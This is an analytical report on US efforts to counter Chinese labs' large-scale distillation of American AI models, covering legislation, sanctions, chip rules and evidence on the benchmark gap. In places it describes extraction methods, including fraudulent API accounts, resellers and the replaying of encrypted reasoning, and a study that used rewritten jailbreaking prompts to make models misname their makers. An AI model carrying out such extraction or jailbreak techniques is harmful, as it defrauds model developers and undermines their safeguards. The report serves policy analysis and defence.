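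The newspaper's summary does not mention the Model Theft Act, which suggests that negotiators left it out, but it could still be in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which has nine divisions, including one titled "Other Matters". If the Model Theft Act does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even if the president signed it on 31 December, the first assessment would not be due until the end of June 2027.

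A smaller proposal from October would have NIST write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One of its sponsors said that distillation rewards stealing over innovation, but such guidance helps the companies under attack without penalizing the attackers.

### Objections and proposed amendments

The most practical objection to the Model Theft Act is that it could bring cloud providers heavy compliance work. Industry groups raised this with Congress, and Just Security called the concern legitimate. The bill's definition of account sellers covers only foreign businesses, so an American cloud company could not be put on the public list. But if Commerce put Moonshot on the Entity List, the cloud company would still have to check whether any customer was Moonshot, a subsidiary or someone buying on Moonshot's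 behalf. Under blocking sanctions, it would also have to check payments, hosting and licences. Just Security suggested that officials reduce the disruption by allowing time to wind down existing contracts and by issuing general licences, which permit a whole category of transactions.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Michelle Lopes Maldonado supported the bill but objected to its reliance on terms of service. She noted that companies write these terms themselves, change them often and use them to forbid much that is harmless. A company could in effect widen a federal sanctions law by editing its website. She proposed penalising only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would spare the French start-up and fit the strongest complaint against the Chinese companies, which is about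 how they got access. It would miss a company like SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts from data vendors, but the current wording might miss SenseTime too, because it refers to "querying" a model.

Maldonado also wanted a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list. The government would probably rely heavily on what AI companies told it, and a wrongly accused business would have trouble answering evidence it could not see. Public evidence would also help outsiders catch mistakes. They could spot the September advisory's impossible dates for DeepSeek only because the models' release dates are public. She also asked for explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development, and for an explanation of how the government's own training of military models fits the standards it wants to impose on others.

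IAPS proposed amendments to toughen the bill. One would treat every identified attacker as a participant in significant trade-secret theft, making it easier to use the 2022 sanctions law. This would avoid the difficult question of whether answers that a company sells to customers can be secret. It would also let officials punish a breach of contract as theft, which makes Maldonado's narrower definition more important. IAPS also proposed letting agencies share companies' reports within the government, barring federal agencies from using an offender's models, and requiring annual updates for five years instead of three. The ban on federal use would cost Chinese developers little, since they are unlikely to earn much from American agencies.

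### Threats and summits

American diplomats raised distillation with China well before any US official publicly threatened penalties. On 24 April, the day after the White House issued memorandum NSTM-4, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May.

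In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies' covert distillation crosses into theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. The US trade representative and a senior State Department official made similar accusations of theft that week. The administration had already considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List because of the risks from their open models, but now it promised to protect open models while punishing large-scale covert distillation. That distinction matters to the many American businesses that use cheap Chinese models, though a penalty on Moonshot could still hurt them.

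China made threats of its own. In July it denounced the three chip measures proposed for the defence bill as a danger to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September its commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures over distillation. These threats matter because China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. It announced broad export controls on rare earths in October 2025 and suspended the controls a month later as part of a trade truce.

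As part of that truce, Washington suspended for a year a rule that bears directly on distillation. The Commerce Department had issued the rule six weeks earlier, in September 2025, to extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The suspension showed Chinese officials that they could bargain over the Entity List.

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the first two meetings had produced a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. She mentions no agreement on distillation, and the chip disputes remained unresolved after Shenzhen. A consultant at the summit told her that farm trade was much easier to advance than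 AI or export controls. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, so a penalty on a major Chinese company in late 2026 would have come during negotiations.

### The November rule on chips abroad

Chinese companies that cannot import advanced American chips have been able to rent them in other countries, because older export controls depended mostly on where a chip went. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could buy chips and rent them to a developer in Shanghai, which could use them over the internet.

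On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule against this practice, which took effect on 19 November. It targets companies headquartered in the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. According to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must investigate their customers, including anyone who indirectly owns or controls them. A Chinese developer should therefore be unable to avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. As with fraudulent API accounts, enforcement depends on whether the seller can identify the real customer.

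The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that chips sent to these countries were unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Commerce issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which let it skip the usual public comment period.

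In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years. IAPS and other supporters of action against distillation had wanted something like it. In June, FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) named remote access and distillation as two of the ways China was catching up.

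The rule is still a chip control, not a penalty for distillation. It applies whether or not officials can show that a company extracted anything, so a Chinese developer that has never sent a prompt to Claude faces the same limit as Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot escape the limit by closing its accounts. Like other chip controls, the rule does little to stop a company from collecting a model's answers. It can only make it harder to find chips for training, on those answers or anything else.

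### Do unused threats give leverage?

A Just Security article argued for keeping penalties optional so that officials can use them to bargain with the companies and in wider talks with Beijing. It recommended starting with the Entity List and moving to blocking sanctions if the campaigns continued, first against the laboratories and then against the resellers that helped them.

Sceptics answer that Washington rarely follows through. A company that sees accusations in April, July and September but no penalty by December may reasonably conclude that extraction is tolerated. IAPS therefore wanted the White House to announce which legal powers it would use and how it would enforce them. That would make the threat of penalties more believable while leaving officials free to decide individual cases.

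A threat of sanctions deters distillation only if a developer expects to lose more by distilling than by stopping. Suppose distillation saves a developer $50 million and blocking sanctions would cost it $500 million. If the developer cares only about money, the threat works only if distilling raises its chance of being blocked by more than ten percentage points. A company will carry on if it expects to escape punishment, or if it expects Washington to block it whether or not it stops. Broad chip controls can therefore weaken a threat about distillation, since they punish developers that stop as much as those that don't.

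The warnings in April did not stop the campaigns. In September, Anthropic published counts of extraction by Moonshot and DeepSeek for periods between May and July, although the State Department had reportedly named both companies in its April instructions. The effect of Bessent's more specific threat is harder to judge. OpenAI was still seeing the campaign it linked to Moonshot days after his post, but that is too little time for a company to change its behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI also strengthened their defences that autumn, so even a clear fall in extraction since then would not show that the threat had worked.

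The sceptics have the better case so far, because discretion is useful when Chinese companies believe that a penalty is likely, and they have little reason to believe that yet. Washington could change this by first penalising a reseller outside China that sells thousands of false accounts. That would be less risky than starting with Alibaba, because few American businesses depend on such a reseller and Beijing would have less reason to retaliate. Adding the reseller to the Entity List would have little effect if it needs no American exports, but blocking sanctions could cut it off from the banks and payment companies it uses to buy access.

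## How much does Chinese AI progress depend on distillation?

Blocking distillation can slow Chinese developers only if they depend on it, and nobody has directly measured how much they do. The ideal experiment would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with American models' answers and once without, but only the model's developer could do that. Outsiders have to rely on rough estimates of how much text the distillation campaigns collected, small experiments on student models, and comparisons with other possible causes of Chinese progress.

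### Officials, analysts and insiders disagree

US officials attribute the most to distillation. In the September advisory, they called it the core of the six companies' development strategy. In the Reuters review carried by AsiaOne, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters did not name any of the three, and each side had an obvious interest in the answer it gave.

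The summary of Sunny Cheung's review for the Jamestown Foundation calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models, but the conclusion says that distillation's role is not decisive.

In February, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were probably a small team's experiment and would make a negligible difference to its V4 model. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough to improve their models' post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training). Even for them, he would not call distillation a crucial factor, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as months gained on American companies. His view of DeepSeek looks much less plausible now, because Anthropic later attributed 12.1 million exchanges to the company in two weeks of July.

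Interconnected, a different newsletter with a similar name, whose writer had visited most of the leading laboratories, argued that independent Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they are short of good training data. Laboratories inside large technology groups such as Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent need distillation less because they can use data from the group's other businesses.

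Anthropic's September figures fit this theory poorly, because Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges and Xiaomi appears too. ByteDance and Tencent fit it better, because neither Anthropic's report nor the advisory names them. Alibaba may also use distillation because it is cheap and convenient, even though the company could manage without it.

### How much text is 13 million exchanges?

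Anthropic counted exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens. Converting MiniMax's 13 million exchanges into tokens requires guessing their length. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. According to MeriTalk, the US agencies described billions of tokens across millions of interactions, which would suggest an average nearer 1,000, but that description is too loose to establish the figure.

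The table compares the result with an assumed 15 trillion tokens of pre-training data, about what DeepSeek reported for V3, and with the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped build.

| Tokens per exchange | Total for 13 million exchanges | Share of pre-training data | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 billion | 0.09% | 0.65 |
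| 5,000 | 65 billion | 0.4% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 130 billion | 0.9% | 6.5 |
| 25,000 | 325 billion | 2.2% | 16 |

The collected text is tiny beside the pre-training data at every length, but it is several times what Olmo 3's developers used for fine-tuning at every length except the shortest. Lambert thought a tenfold increase on Olmo 3's set would be very reasonable, so MiniMax could have used most of the collected text.

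The higher totals probably count the same text many times. When a model works through a long programming task, the software normally resends the whole conversation at every step. If a task takes 20 exchanges and each adds 1,000 tokens, the exchanges grow from 1,000 tokens to 20,000. They total 210,000 tokens, or 10,500 per exchange, but only 20,000 of those tokens are new. Lambert's lower assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange is therefore compatible with MiniMax having collected only about 13 billion tokens of distinct text, some of which would be its own prompts and files rather than Claude's answers.

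At 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 151 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the assumed pre-training data and more than seven times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. At 10,000 tokens each, they would total 1.5 trillion, or 10 per cent of the pre-training data. That much text, if mostly distinct, could affect more than the final stages of training.

### Why a few good examples can matter more

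A developer can gain far more from distillation than the volume of data suggests. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, to distil its R1 model into smaller ones, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis of how companies with little computing power stay close to those with a lot. The smaller models were strong at mathematical reasoning, although the number of examples was only about 6 per cent of the number of MiniMax's exchanges. Hu and colleagues noticeably improved a base model with fewer than 920 examples.

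Small sets of examples can work because they mostly teach a base model to use what it already knows. Developers also use them late in training, when there is much less other data to dilute their effect.

Token counts also don't measure the value of grading. If Claude grades 100 attempts at a problem and the developer trains the student model on the best one, Claude's grades determine what the student learns, even though it isn't trained on any of Claude's text.

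More data can also bring no benefit, as the first careful study of imitating ChatGPT found.

### What students gain in experiments

In 2023 many people believed that free models would soon match ChatGPT by training on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, about 70 paid raters judged some 70 per cent of the best imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

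On standard tests, however, the imitators did no better than their base models at general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to produce confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong, and the raters had not noticed the errors. Training them on more conversations barely helped, but starting from a larger base model helped a lot.

Narrow imitation worked far better than broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers like those in one factual test, and a model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's score on it. The campaigns of 2026 look more like this second experiment, because they targeted particular skills such as programming and tool use. Chinese developers also have much stronger base models than a university team had in 2023. The study's warning about broad copying is still useful,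 but its pessimistic conclusion about distillation as a whole is outdated.

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models shows what changed once teacher models' outputs included their reasoning. The table uses figures collected by Epoch AI and gives scores on a math competition (AIME), a broader set of math problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
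|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to the 671-billion-parameter R1 in mathematics but lagged further behind in science, which requires more knowledge. The smallest did little better on the four-choice science questions than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

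DeepSeek's R1 paper also reported that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled version. But when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning alone to its own, far larger base model, the score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The resulting model, R1-Zero, had no worked examples to imitate, although its base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. Distillation thus gave a small model a large advantage, but a developer with a strong base model and enough chips could reach most of the same performance without it.

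*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how well commercial American models could teach a small model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. On a set of school maths problems, the small model scored 0.8 per cent with no extra training and 3.4 per cent when trained only on questions and final answers. When trained on reasoning from Gemini, Claude or GPT models, it scored between 52 and 55 per cent. Training on summaries of the reasoning gave smaller but still useful gains.

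The jump from 0.8 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a score that low probably means that the untrained model did not answer in the form the test required. Meta reported 77.7 per cent on the same problems for its own fine-tuned version of the model, so training on the three American teachers' outputs improved the student less than ordinary fine-tuning had. The gains on harder problems were also modest. Training on answers alone raised the score to 11.3 per cent, and adding the reasoning raised it to between 12.1 and 16.3 per cent.

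These student models are all far smaller than a Chinese flagship model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly a thousand times as many as the Llama model. The results make it very likely that distillation improves particular skills cheaply, but they cannot show how much it added to K3.

### Why resemblance to Claude or GPT is weak proof

A distilled model may carry traces of the models it was trained to imitate. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traces in two ways. Cheung relied on this study when he argued that many Chinese models were distilled from Western ones.

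The first test used jailbreaking prompts to get a model to misstate who had made it. Software repeatedly rewrote the prompts that worked, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The strict scoring counted only answers in which a model claimed to be another known model. On that measure, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max each scored 0.25, or about one answer in four. Excluding prompts that already contained identifying words lowered DeepSeek-V3's score to 0.07, so the prompts themselves may have suggested many of the wrong names.

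The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an American model, did worse than either of them, scoring 0.288. Microsoft used GPT's answers to help build Phi-4, but Phi-4 did not get the highest score, because it mostly said that Microsoft had made it. Fine-tuning can almost erase the sign. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.211, and the fine-tuned version scored zero. The test can therefore miss a model that learned from GPT if its developer has taught it its own name.

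In the second test, an AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how closely a model's answers resembled those of GPT-4o. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, compared with 3.90 for the French model Mistral Large 2 and 3.74 for Claude. ByteDance's Doubao scored only 3.72. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers raised its score, so the measure responds to distillation, but it also responds to other things.

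Lee and colleagues' scores show that resemblance is an unreliable measure of distillation. On a set of maths problems, R1 scored 4.68 for resemblance to OpenAI's o1-preview, while the smaller models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1 scored between 3.24 and 3.78 for resemblance to R1. Lee and colleagues did not draw out this comparison, but if resemblance measured distillation, R1 would have learned more from o1-preview than the smaller models learned from R1. A likelier explanation is that strong models tend to write similar solutions to the same maths problem, while weaker ones make mistakes.

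Models also misidentify themselves for reasons other than distillation. The 2024 study *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* recorded that Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Wenxin, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu, when a user asked in Chinese. Gemini probably picked up the name from text on the web, not from distilling Baidu's model.

A watermark would be stronger evidence. Some developers can make a model favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect but readers do not notice. The pattern can survive in another model trained on its answers. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Outsiders could check the claim if the government published its tests. Even then, a watermark would show that the training data included text from American models,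 but not how much that text improved the Chinese model.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Developers' papers are better evidence of what they did. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies had developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepared the material used to train smaller domestic models.

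Two of AsiaOne's examples show how specific the uses can be. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers before training small Qwen models on them. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, and trained a smaller model to do the planning.

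The Chinese government also encourages distillation, though not specifically from American models. In January 2026, eight agencies published a policy package on using AI in manufacturing, which supports distillation along with other kinds of training. A factory that wants a cheap model to inspect parts could just as well distil a Chinese one. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials complained about the collection of American models' answers. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

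The review is good evidence that the practice is common and that researchers saw little need to hide it. It is weaker evidence that Chinese AI progress depends on the practice, because both examples involve small student models and specific tasks, and GPT-4o was well behind the frontier by February 2026. A paper about using GPT-4o also does not show whether the team could have got similar results from a Chinese model.

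### How else followers keep up

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company that spends so much less can try to catch up by developing better methods, copying other companies' methods, or training on their models' answers. But a method can close the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

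Original research does not obviously do that. DeepSeek has produced advances, including its memory-saving attention design and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. A shortage of chips may also push a developer to try risky ideas for using them more efficiently. But richer companies can run more experiments and hire more of the best people. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The most important inventions of recent years, such as reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of chips.

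Copying published or leaked ideas helps followers catch up. After Google DeepMind announced its protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, a small academic team with little public information came fairly close to matching it within seven months. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Knowing that something works saves a follower from many failed experiments. Americans can learn from Chinese ideas too, for example by reading DeepSeek's papers.

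Of the three routes, Epoch AI thought distillation favoured poorer companies most. It guessed that training on a stronger model's answers could cut the computing power needed by a factor of several across a broad range of skills, and by much more on a narrow test, but probably not by enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. With a threefold saving, a company in that position could work as though it had three-tenths. Epoch AI itself called its evidence for this estimate shoddy. One of its examples, Olmo 3, matched or beat similar models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons.

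This analysis covers how Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones, but most of their progress only keeps pace with American progress. A Chinese model released in 2026 is better than one from 2024 largely for the same reasons that American models improved, including larger training runs, better data and more reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, and distilling Claude does not provide the chips needed to train it. An official who credits distillation with narrowing the gap is therefore claiming less than one who credits it with Chinese AI as a whole.

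Even the narrowing has several possible causes. The commentator scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on a popular index since some point between August and October 2025, and wondered whether large-scale distillation had begun then. Other explanations in the article were that followers can see which direction works, that the index rewards skills that are easy to practise by reinforcement learning, and that the comparison used the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. The US agencies date the first campaigns to late 2024, most of a year before the acceleration, so the timing supports the distillation theory only if the early campaigns were too small to matter. scaling01 concluded that distillation had contributed, but by an unknown amount.

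### What could replace American answers

A developer depends on distillation only to the extent that it lacks another source of good training data. American companies buy much of their best training material from firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay engineers, scientists and other professionals to solve problems and write down how they did it. China has no comparable industry, according to the newsletter Interconnected, and one Chinese team gave up on local suppliers because their work was poor. Building such an industry would take money and demand, and China has both. Interconnected therefore expected that cutting off distillation completely would set Chinese developers back temporarily and hurt start-ups most.

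That seems right for skills that many people can demonstrate, such as ordinary programming. Experts are slower and more expensive than an API, so Chinese developers would still lose time and money. They could also distil open-weight models whose licences allow it, including one another's.

Reinforcement learning is a less complete substitute because it needs the chips that Chinese developers are short of. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, its developer has to generate about 1,000 attempts to get one correct solution to learn from. A teacher model that solves such problems half the time needs only about two attempts, which run on its owner's chips. Lambert described distillation in Interconnects as a shortcut to more computing power, and far easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. On this reasoning, tighter chip controls make Chinese developers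 more dependent on answers from American models, and losing those answers would hurt them most on the hardest problems, which their own models almost never solve.

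## Has the coordinated response slowed the spread of advanced AI?

If Chinese developers depend on American models' answers, losing access to those answers should delay them. Two of them, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and Moonshot, had reportedly begun to slow down by late November 2026. The reports attribute this to chip restrictions and American companies' own defences. There is very little evidence that coordination contributed to the slowdown.

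### What counts as slowing

Suppose the first Chinese model to reach some level of ability does so six months after the first American model. The American response has slowed the spread of that ability if the lag would have been shorter without the response. Nobody can observe how long the lag would have been, so any answer is an estimate.

Several causes can lengthen the lag at once. Each American company defends its own models and would do so without coordination. Coordination may add to that protection, for example if a warning from Anthropic lets Google close accounts it would have missed. Chip restrictions also slow training, whether or not a developer distils.

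In a hypothetical case, these measures together stretch the lag from six months to twelve. If companies' own defences added two months, chip restrictions three and a half, and coordination half a month, coordination would account for only a twelfth of the increase. Someone who saw only the doubling could wrongly credit coordination with all of it. The real effects would also not simply add together, because losing a teacher model hurts a developer more when it is short of chips.

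The lag can also grow because American companies speed up. Epoch AI expected these companies to use their best models to accelerate their own research, which could increase the lag even if Chinese developers improved as fast as before.

### What Reuters reported on 26 November

The most direct evidence of a slowdown is a Reuters report citing unnamed people familiar with the two Chinese companies. The table combines the version of that report in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) with details from *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

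| Reported effect | Cause given | Already happening? |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI's GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Better safeguards, in part, according to one of two people | Yes |
| GLM-5.5 could slip again, to early 2027 or later | The new chip rule | No |
| Moonshot's distillation work slowed | Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |
| Moonshot's gap between major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more | Losing all overseas computing power | No |

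Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, about a month behind schedule. The person who mentioned safeguards said they were only part of the reason for the delay, so they may have delayed the release by weeks or just a few days. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.AI released that week, and a training run that much larger can easily fall behind without outside interference. The chip rule probably explains little of the original delay, because it took effect only on 19 November.

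The admission is decent evidence that American safeguards hindered Z.AI, but poor evidence of how much. Someone close to the company might prefer to blame the safeguards for its own mistakes. However, Chinese developers also have good reason to hide any dependence on answers from American models, which makes the admission more believable.

On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. This claim needs outside testing, but if it is true, Z.AI's customers lost little by waiting for GLM-5.5.

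Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, was not late, because Kimi K3 came out in mid-July and the usual six months would put K4 in mid-January 2027. The forecast of twelve months or more is for a case in which Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, which a chip restriction would cause. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, and Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3, according to a report by The Information cited in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

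The safeguards that reportedly slowed both companies are ones OpenAI and Anthropic built into their own products. Coordination may have helped, for instance if one developer warned the other that distillers were replaying encrypted reasoning, but the public record doesn't show that this happened. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also described the government and the American developers clamping down at the same time, so it is hard to say which of them caused any later delay.

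Even a real delay at Z.AI might not lengthen China's overall lag, which depends on whichever Chinese company reaches a given capability first. The leader changes often, so holding back one company for a month may change only which Chinese company leads. CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek's V4 Pro replaced it in April 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in June, and Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in hacking tests in July.

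### Has the measured gap changed since April?

Stanford's annual AI Index compares American and Chinese models using ratings from Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, and was 2.7 per cent in March 2026. These percentages are hard to interpret because the rating scale has no natural zero. If the leader's rating is about 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

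Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index. Using approximate values read off Epoch AI's chart, an October 2026 report by the think tank SCSP put the American lead over China at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and China's Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points. The top American score rose from about 142 to 163 between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, or roughly 1.2 points a month. At that pace, a 9-point gap would be a lag of seven or eight months, and a 5-point gap about four months.

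CAISI estimates the lag directly. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI can then compare a model's release date with that of an older American model of the same ability. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, performed about as well as GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

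In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released on 16 June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Arena ratings, from Stanford | 1.7% in February 2025 | 2.7% in March 2026 |
| Epoch AI's index, from SCSP | 9 points in November 2025 | 5 points in July 2026 |
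| CAISI's estimated lag | 8 months in April 2026 | 6 months in June 2026 |

Both measures that extend beyond April show a narrower gap, but most of the response had not yet happened, so this doesn't mean it failed. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out before OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign it linked to Moonshot, before the September advisory, and before Anthropic announced its new safeguards in October. Much of their training took place even earlier. The June and July figures therefore predate most of the response, and none of these measures covers a Chinese model released since.

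CAISI also changed its tests between April and July. V4 Pro had done badly at abstract reasoning, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 do not include a test of it. Part of the drop from eight months to six may come from that change.

The figures do give a baseline. In early April, Epoch AI judged that the gap had been roughly steady and was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It gave computing power as the main reason and quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying the gap might be widening. If the gap widens in 2027, Epoch AI might have predicted some of that change even without any action against distillation.

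### Why benchmarks may flatter distilled models

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag more than any defence is likely to. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. The table shows the percentage of each test that three models completed.

| Test | Available to developers? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
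|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly not | 79 | 46 | – |

The Chinese models were within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the public science and software tests, but more than 30 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private. Distillation could produce this pattern, because developers often use it to teach skills for tasks whose answers a program can check, and public benchmarks mostly test the same kind of skill. Epoch AI warned that distilled models may do well on a particular set of benchmarks but worse in general. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models often recall facts less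 well than their teachers.

The evidence is only suggestive, though. A developer that has never distilled anything can also train its models for public tests. The hacking challenges are public too, and the Chinese models did just as badly on them as on the private tests, so a test's difficulty must matter as well as its secrecy.

Kimi K3 shows how widely measures can differ. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of building web pages and other user interfaces. K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published results from 41 hacking tasks. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of them, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

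The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. That is plausible, because American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so anyone distilling their models would collect few good examples. But K3 may just have had less reinforcement learning on hacking, which requires many chips.

If distillation raises benchmark scores more than it raises other abilities, stopping it would also lower the scores more. The measured gap would then widen more than the real one, making the response look more successful than it was. CAISI's private tests are much better for judging the response than the benchmarks developers choose for their announcements.

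### Ways round the response

A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had responded to the safeguards by starting to distill models from Google and Meta, whose latest versions were attractive substitutes. None of the three companies immediately commented, according to *Moonshot AI Reportedly Uses Google and Meta Outputs* (Abdullahi, 2026).

The switch seems to go well beyond Moonshot, though the reporting relies entirely on unnamed people. In early December, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers were turning to Gemini. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), a summary of the same report, stated that Google DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures.

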